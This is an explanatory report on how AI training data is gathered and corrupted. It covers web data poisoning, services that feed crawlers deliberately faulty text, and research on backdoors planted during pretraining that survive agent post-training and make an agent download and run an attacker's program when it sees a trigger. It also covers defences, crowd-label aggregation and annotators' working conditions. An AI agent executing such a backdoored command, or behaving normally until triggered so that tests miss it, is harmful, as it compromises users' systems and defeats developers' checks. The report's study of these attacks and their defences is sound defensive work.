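Advertisements turned out to be useless for planting bad data, although they also put outsiders' words on other people's pages. A web page usually arrives with an empty slot, and the visitor's browser runs a small program to fetch the advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs, so its copy contains only the empty slot.

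To test how planted comments affect a model, the team also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When the passages made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model did so 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, shrinking the gap from 19 points to less than 3. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest.

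### Traps and poisoning services already in use

Some website owners already serve bad data to AI crawlers on purpose. They can use a crawler trap, or tarpit, which answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. Nepenthes, a tarpit released in January 2025, fills its pages with text made by stringing together words that often follow one another.

Poison Fountain, which started a year later, aims to damage the models themselves. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its members regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and are said to work for large American AI companies. Website owners who join forward crawlers' requests to the service, which replies with freshly generated text or code containing deliberate errors.

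Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these replies in August 2026 and had three people check a sample by hand. Of 164 code samples, 66.5% had at least one defect, such as broken logic or a misused function. The researchers then ran all the code they had collected through the public filter for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The filter passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the hosting site GitHub. Among the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the filter barely reduced the share of bad code. It mainly checks the code's form, so it can miss code that is grammatically correct but does the opposite of what it should.

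The share of the service's prose that survived varied more, from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on which of three public pipelines the team used. None of the pipelines removed the prose because of its errors. Most rejections came from a rule on the form of the text, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

Judging from public archives, little of this material has reached training data so far. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched two 2025 crawls in FineWeb, which together hold more than 443 million documents, and found a single Nepenthes page. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with a confidence score of 98.5%. StarCoder2's training data comes from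 code repositories, not web pages, so the defective code could reach it only if somebody uploaded that code to a repository.

The researchers didn't train any models on the tools' output, so its effect is unknown. Unrelated mistakes probably do less damage per document than a backdoor, because every document used to plant a backdoor trains the model toward the same behavior.

An AI system can repeat a planted falsehood even if nobody has poisoned its training set. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a hoax that led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such a summary draws on pages the system looks up when someone asks, so the falsehood can appear within hours and disappear once the page is gone, without anyone retraining the model.

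### Does the poison survive later training?

Souly and colleagues stopped their experiments before the post-training that every commercial chatbot goes through, and Graf and colleagues used only a short version of it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a backdoor with more extensive post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean examples, clean preference data and practice on tasks with checkable results to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

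The backdoor survived all three stages. With an ordinary-looking trigger that can turn up in a user's own request, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare trigger that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have noticed nothing.

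These results seem to contradict those of Graf and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect as models got larger. The results probably differ because the two teams planted different things. A general preference for Boeing affects many answers, so ordinary fine-tuning can change it, but a backdoor affects answers only when its trigger appears, and clean training data never pairs the trigger with a correct response.

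A trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive later training either. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted in an earlier stage of fine-tuning. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors outlasted safety training, and adds that nobody yet knows how to remove them effectively from a deployed model. Survival evidently depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows, and researchers can't yet predict it.

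The agent experiment also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, as a 0.1% share meant about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 tries for each. This figure comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, and they didn't test the more effective ordinary trigger at such low doses. The result is still worrying because an agent with millions of users runs a great many times, but it doesn't show that a small, constant number of documents can reliably plant a dangerous action.

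Even this command was a fixed string of text. A model that hid a different, subtle flaw in every program it wrote would be more dangerous, but nobody has shown that poisoned web pages can teach a model to do this lastingly. None of these teams poisoned a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights and go through much longer post-training, and their developers use private filters that outsiders can't test. Hu and colleagues expect these models to be at least as vulnerable, because their attacks worked better on larger models in every set-up they tried. They tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion weights, which is weak evidence for that forecast, but their results give no reason to expect larger models to be immune.

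### What developers can do

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to an attack first, and the defender can then take time to inspect the data and, later, the model. This only helps developers who keep good records and know what to look for.

One defence is to track provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and who has handled it since. CISA's *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, gives joint guidance on this from American agencies and, according to the NSA, cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends checking the origin of all outside datasets, using digital signatures and requiring vendors to verify what they supply, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). These measures suit licensed archives and bought datasets well, but are much harder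 to apply to billions of web pages by people unknown to the developer.

Developers can also train on a stored snapshot with checksums instead of downloading pages afresh, which rules out later changes. But a checksum only shows that a file hasn't changed, so it can't detect a false comment that was already on the page when somebody made the snapshot. Delaying a snapshot's release helps with sites that have active editors. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold back each copy and apply its editors' corrections before releasing it. In their data, editors made about half of their reversals within five minutes of the original edit, and 90% within a day.

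Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the rest of a page. A pipeline could remove them, filter them more strictly, or compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. Removing all comments would be simplest but would discard many useful corrections and answers.

Checks on the content itself are improving but remain unreliable. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 planted examples among 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters. Most set-ups found none. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of planted examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were actually planted. The test used fine-tuning examples, but web pages are more varied and are unlikely to be easier to filter. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive filtering even when the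 defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets.

Results for captioned images are more encouraging. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for groups of examples that could together push a model in one direction, and it suppressed many kinds of attack across 19 set-ups. But it also discards harmless examples when the data contains no poison, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

Another defence is to have a second model rewrite the training text, which works well against crude attacks. When Graf and colleagues tried it, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept the meaning of about two-thirds of the false claims. An accurate paraphrase of a false claim is still false, so this defence also needs a way to check facts.

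Developers can also help protect agents without finding the poisoned data. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent eventually has to issue a command, which other software can intercept. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sealed-off environment with as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky operations. These controls also help against harmful commands with other causes, including ordinary mistakes. They don't help with a chatbot that has learned to favour one aircraft maker, because its answers contain no risky command to block.

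## How are many people's judgements turned into one label?

A label often combines several people's answers, because one person working quickly for a few cents can easily misread the question or click the wrong button. The customer has to decide how to word the question, how many people should answer it, and what to do when they disagree.

### How a labelling job runs

Suppose a company wants to sort 10,000 photographs by what they show. According to Amazon's guide to Mechanical Turk, written before the service closed, each photograph becomes a separate task, small enough to do in a web browser, so hundreds of people can work at once. The customer writes the instructions, sets the payment per task and chooses how many workers answer each one. In Amazon's example for its newer labelling service, 600 items with three workers each make 1,800 tasks. At five cents an answer, that would cost $90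 before fees, compared with $30 for one answer per item.

Customers could also restrict who saw their tasks. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists filters for a worker's country, approval rate and number of approved tasks. But an approval rate is weak evidence of quality. Mechanical Turk automatically approved any answer the customer hadn't reviewed within 30 days (Amazon, 2026), so a high rate could partly reflect unreviewed answers.

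Customers learn more from a qualification test, in which applicants label a small set of items and the customer compares their answers with known ones or asks an expert to judge them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends such tests for contract annotators as well as for online crowds. People can pass a test and then get careless, so customers also hide check questions with known answers among the ordinary tasks, and sometimes pay bonuses for getting them right. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises that at least 5% of the items should be check questions and that they should look like all the others. At that rate, someone who labels 200 items answers ten check questions. Ten are enough to expose a person who clicks at random, but not to distinguish an annotator who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90%.

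### ImageNet's yes-or-no votes

To build ImageNet, Deng and colleagues showed workers a set of search results, a definition of one category and a link to Wikipedia, and asked them which pictures contained the thing described. This is far easier than naming what is in a picture by choosing among thousands of categories, many of which an untrained person wouldn't know.

Some categories needed more votes than others, because people agree readily on cats but not on Burmese cats. For each category, the team first had at least ten people vote on every picture in a small sample. From these votes, it estimated how likely a picture was to belong to the category after any combination of yes and no answers:

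| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the probability reached a set threshold. With a 95% threshold, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. This limited spending on extra votes to the pictures that needed them. In some categories no picture won a majority, which the team took as a sign that the concept is hard to illustrate.

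A yes-or-no question about one label doesn't reveal whether another label would fit better. A photograph of a cat on a sofa deserves a yes for both "cat" and "sofa", but the ImageNet competition gave each picture only one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that its researchers checked 1,500 of the competition's pictures and found five errors. That is an excellent result for the question the workers answered, but it doesn't show that each label names the main object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a later study that asked people to label every distinct object in a picture. The researchers first had to narrow the 1,000 categories to a few candidates per picture, since nobody can choose from a list that long.

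The competition also needed boxes drawn tightly around objects. Voting doesn't suit this task because two people's boxes hardly ever match exactly. Drawing a box takes much longer than answering a multiple-choice question, so collecting several boxes per object would have been expensive. One worker drew a single box, a second checked that it fitted, and a third checked whether any object still lacked one. The organisers hid pictures with known answers among the two checking tasks.

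### What extra votes are worth

The simplest way to combine answers is to take the majority. If each annotator is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Five votes give 94.2% and nine give 98.0%. Each additional vote costs the same but improves the label less. Voting only helps if people are right more often than not. On a misleading yes-or-no question that each person gets right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

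Independence is the weak point of this calculation. Annotators read the same unclear instructions and look at the same blurred picture, so they often make the same mistake. The correlation r between their errors measures this. It is 0 if one person's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 if both always go wrong on the same items. If each of n votes has variance v, their average has the variance

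(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average of m independent votes would have the variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five votes with r = 0.5 are equivalent to m = 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more votes doesn't help much, because m cannot exceed 1 / r, which is 2 here.

The formula describes an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the errors coincide. For example, five annotators might all give the same answer on half of the items because they follow the same cue, and judge the other half independently. If the cue is right 80% of the time, r is 0.5. The majority is then right on 80% of the first half and 94.2% of the second, or 87.1% overall, which is slightly worse than three independent annotators would do.

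Some of the clearest measurements of correlated error come from AI judges, language models that label items or compare answers in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models, since superseded, had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs.

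Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. But the size of the loss depends on the panel. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten other models were worth 3.5 votes on questions from the same benchmark.

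People seem to do better, as Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and draws labels at random from the hundred recorded for each item, so it doesn't account for habits shared within a particular group. The figure is probably lower for a small team with the same training.

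### Weighting annotators without knowing the answers

A majority vote counts a careless answer as much as an expert's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often each observer errs even when nobody knows the true answers. They developed it for patient records, which may be wrong and often can't be checked. Researchers later applied the method to crowdsourced labels.

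The Dawid-Skene model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true category. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are sorting cat pictures, half of which show Burmese cats:

| Annotator | Says "Burmese" when it is | Says "Burmese" when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 5% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% |
| Chloe | 90% | 60% |

Let d(k) be the share of items in category k, and let Aₘ(y, k) be the probability that annotator m answers y when the truth is k. If the annotators err independently on items of the same category, the probability that an item belongs to category k, given their answers y₁, y₂ and so on, is proportional to

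d(k) × A₁(y₁, k) × A₂(y₂, k) × A₃(y₃, k) × …

For one picture, Ben and Chloe answer "Burmese" and Ana disagrees. The formula gives

Burmese: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.020

not Burmese: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.171

The probability that the cat isn't Burmese is therefore 0.171 / (0.171 + 0.020), or about 89%, even though two of the three annotators think it is. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix also shows that Ben's "yes" is weak evidence because he says it so often, but that his "no" is four times as likely for another breed as for a Burmese cat.

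The customer knows neither the matrices nor the true categories, so the method alternates between estimating one and the other. It starts from each category's share of the vote, so if two of three annotators chose "Burmese", the picture provisionally counts as two-thirds of a Burmese cat and one-third of another breed. Adding up each annotator's answers against these fractions gives a first estimate of the matrices and of d(k). The formula then turns these estimates into new probabilities for every picture, which give better matrices, and the two steps repeat until the numbers barely change. This is a case of expectation-maximization, or EM, a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. Amazon's labelling service uses a variant of it to combine category labels for images and text.

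The method can identify Ana as the reliable one even when the others outvote her, because it uses how the three sets of answers vary together over many pictures. With the percentages above, the correlation between Ana's answers and Ben's is 0.31, while the correlation between Ben's and Chloe's is only 0.12. If errors are independent, only the true category can make people's answers vary together, so the person whose answers correlate best with everyone else's must also match the true category most closely.

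The same reasoning explains why the method fails when people share mistakes. If Ben and Chloe had both learned the same wrong rule for recognising Burmese cats, their answers would be strongly correlated, and the method would give them more weight instead of less. With Kohli's judges, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, though on another dataset it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. No weighting can help much when most of the judges make the same mistakes. Even weighting them by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, reached only 72.2% on the sentence pairs.

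The method also needs many answers from each person. A matrix for two categories has four entries, but one for ImageNet's 1,000 categories has a million, and nobody labels enough pictures to fill it in. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes simpler versions with a single accuracy score per annotator. Other versions add a difficulty for each item, because the original assumes that people mislabel sharp pictures as often as blurred ones. The alternating steps can also settle on a poor solution if they start from bad guesses. Hidden check questions can reduce this risk by providing some true answers to start from.

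### Disagreement that isn't error

All these calculations assume that each item has one correct answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a more detailed account of error from survey research and psychology. They split an annotator's tendency to answer correctly into four parts:

tendency = truth + item + annotator + setting

The item may be unclear. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. An annotator may have a lasting weakness, such as too little medical knowledge to judge health claims. The setting may also affect judgements through passing influences such as tiredness or noise. Separating these causes is useful because they need different remedies. For example, rewriting the instructions won't help someone who is tired, and replacing an annotator won't make an ambiguous sentence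 clear.

Chew and colleagues then allow the true label to differ from person to person. Two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may give their own answer consistently. Neither is wrong by their own standard, and a third vote would only show which standard is more common.

Telling such differences from errors requires going back to the same people. The team used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs in which four annotators had explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everybody's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for clear ones. This is partly circular, since they had identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotators' own answers. When they counted an error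 only if people rejected their own earlier label, ambiguous pairs had somewhat fewer errors than clear ones. People mostly stood by their reading of an ambiguous pair even when others read it differently.

The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in interpretation. The evidence is suggestive, but four annotators are very few for studying differences between people. A further analysis looked at whether annotators accepted one another's labels, and found that acceptance depended almost as much on the item as on how strict the reviewer was. The researchers also acknowledge that two people who consistently agree may share a bad shortcut.

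If the differences are real, the developer can use the distribution of answers as the label (say, 60% for one category, 30% for another and 10% for the last). The choice of label also affects how much a panel of judges is worth. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 AI judges on data from the same source as Kohli's. The panel was worth about two independent votes when measured against a single correct label, but it did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen human labels, depending on the task, when measured against the spread of human answers. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the researchers estimate that the panel had already reached at least 94% of its limit.

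### Comparing answers and grading them with rubrics

Categories work well for labelling cats, but not for judging a chatbot's advice on adjusting bicycle brakes, which can be good or bad in many ways. Annotators could rate the advice from 1 to 10, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. Developers therefore often show annotators two answers and ask which is better. These choices are called preference data.

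The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If answers A and B have the scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every score doesn't change these chances. Software finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For example, if people prefer A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and if they prefer B to C four times out of five, the odds are 4 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts odds of 12 to 1 for A over C, or 92%, even if nobody has compared the two.

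Developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and produces a score, to score answers that nobody has compared. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the Bradley-Terry probability of the choices that annotators made.

A single scale can hide the kind of disagreement that Chew and colleagues describe. If 60% of people strongly prefer a short answer and 40% strongly prefer a detailed one, the short answer's score is 0.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred the short answer and chose it 60% of the time. The order of the answers can also influence the choice. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the answer labelled A, although their instructions were meant to prevent this. Showing each answer first about half the time stops this bias from favouring either one on average, but the bias still adds noise.

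A rubric is an expert's list of criteria for judging an answer, with points for each. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets. A mechanic's rubric for the brake question might award four points for checking the pads for wear, three for adjusting the cable tension and three for testing the brakes before riding. It might deduct five points for any advice that leaves a wheel without a working brake. An answer that covers the pads and the final test earns seven points out of ten, or two if it also includes the dangerous advice.

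An expert writes the grading criteria once, and a model can then use them to grade thousands of answers. The criteria also show why an answer scored badly, which a bare preference doesn't. But if the expert forgets a criterion, every grade will leave it out. Running the grading model several times reduces its random errors, but it can't restore the missing criterion or correct one that the model misreads every time. A second expert might notice the omission, unless both were trained to overlook the same thing.

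## Who does the labelling now, and how much of it is done by AI?

Developers still need simple labels, but they increasingly pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write difficult tasks, good answers and rubrics. According to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the industry began to worry around 2025 that progress would stall. Training on annotators' ratings had made chatbots sound clever, but they still couldn't do professional work reliably. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. A financial analysis can't be checked this way, so AI companies started paying professionals to write down what a good one contains.

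### From small tasks to expert contracts

Three Californian companies, Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, supply much of this work. Scale, founded in 2016, built a huge freelance workforce through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier, at first mainly to label images for self-driving cars. Surge recruits more selectively through its platform, DataAnnotation, and checks quality more strictly, according to *Feeding the machine*. It reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, overtaking Scale's $870 million. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment service that interviewed engineers with AI, but so many AI developers asked it for experts that it switched to selling training data. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026.

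These companies sell ratings of chatbot answers, expert-written examples and, increasingly, environments for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries a task many times and the software reinforces the behaviour that scored well. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a supplier that builds a copy of PowerPoint, hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for good slides, and sells the two together. The model can then make thousands of slide decks and learn from the scores without a person looking at each one.

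Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It offered up to $45 an hour to a video editor, $150 to poets and $250 to dermatologists. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or three hours' work at $45 an hour, so few can be working full days at professional rates.

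Rates also vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertisements for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller supplier. These rates don't account for unpaid waiting or show how many hours anyone gets.

The work can stop at any time. A writer whom ifeng calls Katya joined several hundred people on a Mercor project, writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them and detailed criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. The project paused after two days, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Even long-serving workers have little protection.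 Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a consultant for the search company Yandex who had spent two years on a project when all 30 members of his team learned by email that it was over.

### Low-paid labelling in Kenya and elsewhere

Some of the work behind ChatGPT paid far less, as Billy Perrigo reported in a 2023 investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to train a filter for toxic text. Sama's Kenyan labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and that the material had scarred them mentally.

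Sama disputed these figures. It said it asked for 70 passages a shift, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, team leaders and quality checks. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get counselling and refuse distressing material without penalty. Perrigo's account rests on documents as well as interviews, so the basic pay figures are fairly reliable, but the workload is still disputed.

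Similar complaints came from the Philippines. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that 34 of the 36 Remotasks workers it interviewed said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Scale said such delays were exceedingly rare. In 2024, Rest of World reported that Remotasks had stopped operating in Kenya without explaining why.

Not all American data workers are well paid either. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes union research from 2025 in which 86% of data workers had trouble paying their bills and 22% had experienced homelessness. Workers with grievances are probably more likely to answer a union's questions, so these shares may be too high for the whole industry. Bianet reports that Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, intrusive screen monitoring and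 psychological harm from disturbing content. Surge faces claims over unpaid wages.

### How working conditions affect the labels

Pay and time limits affect quality because they determine how carefully annotators can work. A communications expert told Bianet that her client had drastically cut the time allowed for each task and that she got nothing for tasks that ran over. Suppose a mechanic earns $50 for writing a rubric on brake repair in an hour. If she spends another half-hour testing it on sample answers, her rate falls to $33 an hour. If she would lose the whole payment by running over, she has good reason to stop before the hour is up or have a chatbot finish the job. The developer then gets a rubric that looks complete but may lack an important criterion.

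Instability has a similar effect. The expert's project tripled its workforce and kept changing its rubrics, and its managers rarely answered questions about unclear tasks. Her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. People need practice to apply a complicated rubric consistently, and much of that practice is lost if the project ends or they leave.

Higher pay alone won't necessarily fix this. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates for sorting pictures and solving word puzzles. Workers on higher rates did more tasks but were no more accurate. These tasks were simple, and better pay may well attract people with rarer skills. But it doesn't give annotators the time or clear instructions that hard tasks need.

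Suppliers also rely on surveillance. Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their time, partly to check that they work during paid hours and partly to catch them using AI. This software can record that a doctor was typing, but it can't confirm that the medical advice was sound, and it may make a doctor who stops to consult a textbook look less productive than one who guesses.

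Surveillance also hasn't guaranteed that contractors are who they claim to be. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa* describes a Forbes investigation in which former Mercor employees said that North Korean operatives had used stolen identities to get work, some of it on projects for Anthropic. Forbes also reported that an employee who managed Mercor's dealings with Anthropic had registered his father and brother as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mercor says it recovered the money and that clients suffered no loss. These accounts suggest that someone who wants to poison labels could get hired without much difficulty.

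### Rival labs with the same suppliers

AI companies guard their training methods closely, but many of them buy training data from the same few suppliers. The tasks a lab orders show what it wants its next model to do, and its rubrics show what it considers a good answer. This became a problem in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, one of these suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, intended to leave. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites this report and concludes that customers now want neutrality as part of the service. Customers that left Scale got a supplier that no rival partly owned, but they also sent more business to Scale's few large competitors.

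In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect software to AI services. The bad versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It reportedly asked $1 million for the data. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, points out that this is less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. He adds that nobody knows how much training data or information about the labs' methods the gang had.

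Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its data. Meta still hadn't resumed by July 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting on Mercor's finances. Mercor's business showed little visible damage. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and 91% of it came from AI model developers, which suggests that the labs found Mercor hard to replace.

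The breach also made surveillance records a risk for the workers. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* reports that contractors and applicants filed at least seven class actions in about two weeks. One suit alleges that Mercor collected interview recordings, biometric data and data from monitoring people's computers, and passed them to its partners. Mercor called the claims speculative and promised to fight them in court.

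American suppliers also serve Chinese labs. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and win more clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it already works with some Chinese developers but put their share of revenue below 1%, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He denied helping anyone copy American models. Forbes had reported a share of roughly 2% for the second quarter, a figure repeated in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). At Mercor's reported annual revenue rate of $2 billion, even 2% would be only about $40 million a year.

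The total for all suppliers is larger but less certain. Forbes estimated that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces the estimate to two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk named nine suppliers with links to Chinese labs, but its evidence varied by supplier and doesn't show that all nine sold training environments.

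These sales matter because a small amount of expert work can change a model noticeably. Mercor reported that after training on 1,928 tasks by its specialists, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model solved 27% of a separate set of 480 problems at the first attempt, up from 16%. Mercor was testing its own product, and the result doesn't show how far the skill carries over to other work. Still, it helps explain why critics want the US government to restrict data as well as chips. Some suppliers also sell the same ready-made dataset to several customers, so any mistakes in it can end up in models from competing companies.

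### Annotators who secretly use AI

Customers who pay for human judgement may get chatbot output instead. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) tested this on Mechanical Turk a few months after ChatGPT's release. They offered workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, which is slow for a person but easy for a language model. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers.

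To find the AI-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries from before ChatGPT and on 320 that ChatGPT had written for the same task. It was right on 99% of the examples held back from training. It gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. With so few summaries, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

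The researchers had also recorded workers' keystrokes, which they used to check the classifier. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because many workers pasted parts of the original abstract and edited them. But of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier flagged 10 as AI-written, which is consistent with workers copying text from a chatbot.

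A larger follow-up used Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave a similar task to 168 workers and flagged 33.3% of their summaries. A raw count like this includes some human texts and misses some AI-written ones. If the classifier catches a share t of AI-written texts and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, the share it flags overall is

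f = p × t + (1 − p) × e

where p is the true share of AI-written texts. Solving for p gives

p = (f − e) / (t − e)

This correction raised the team's estimate slightly, to 35.4%.

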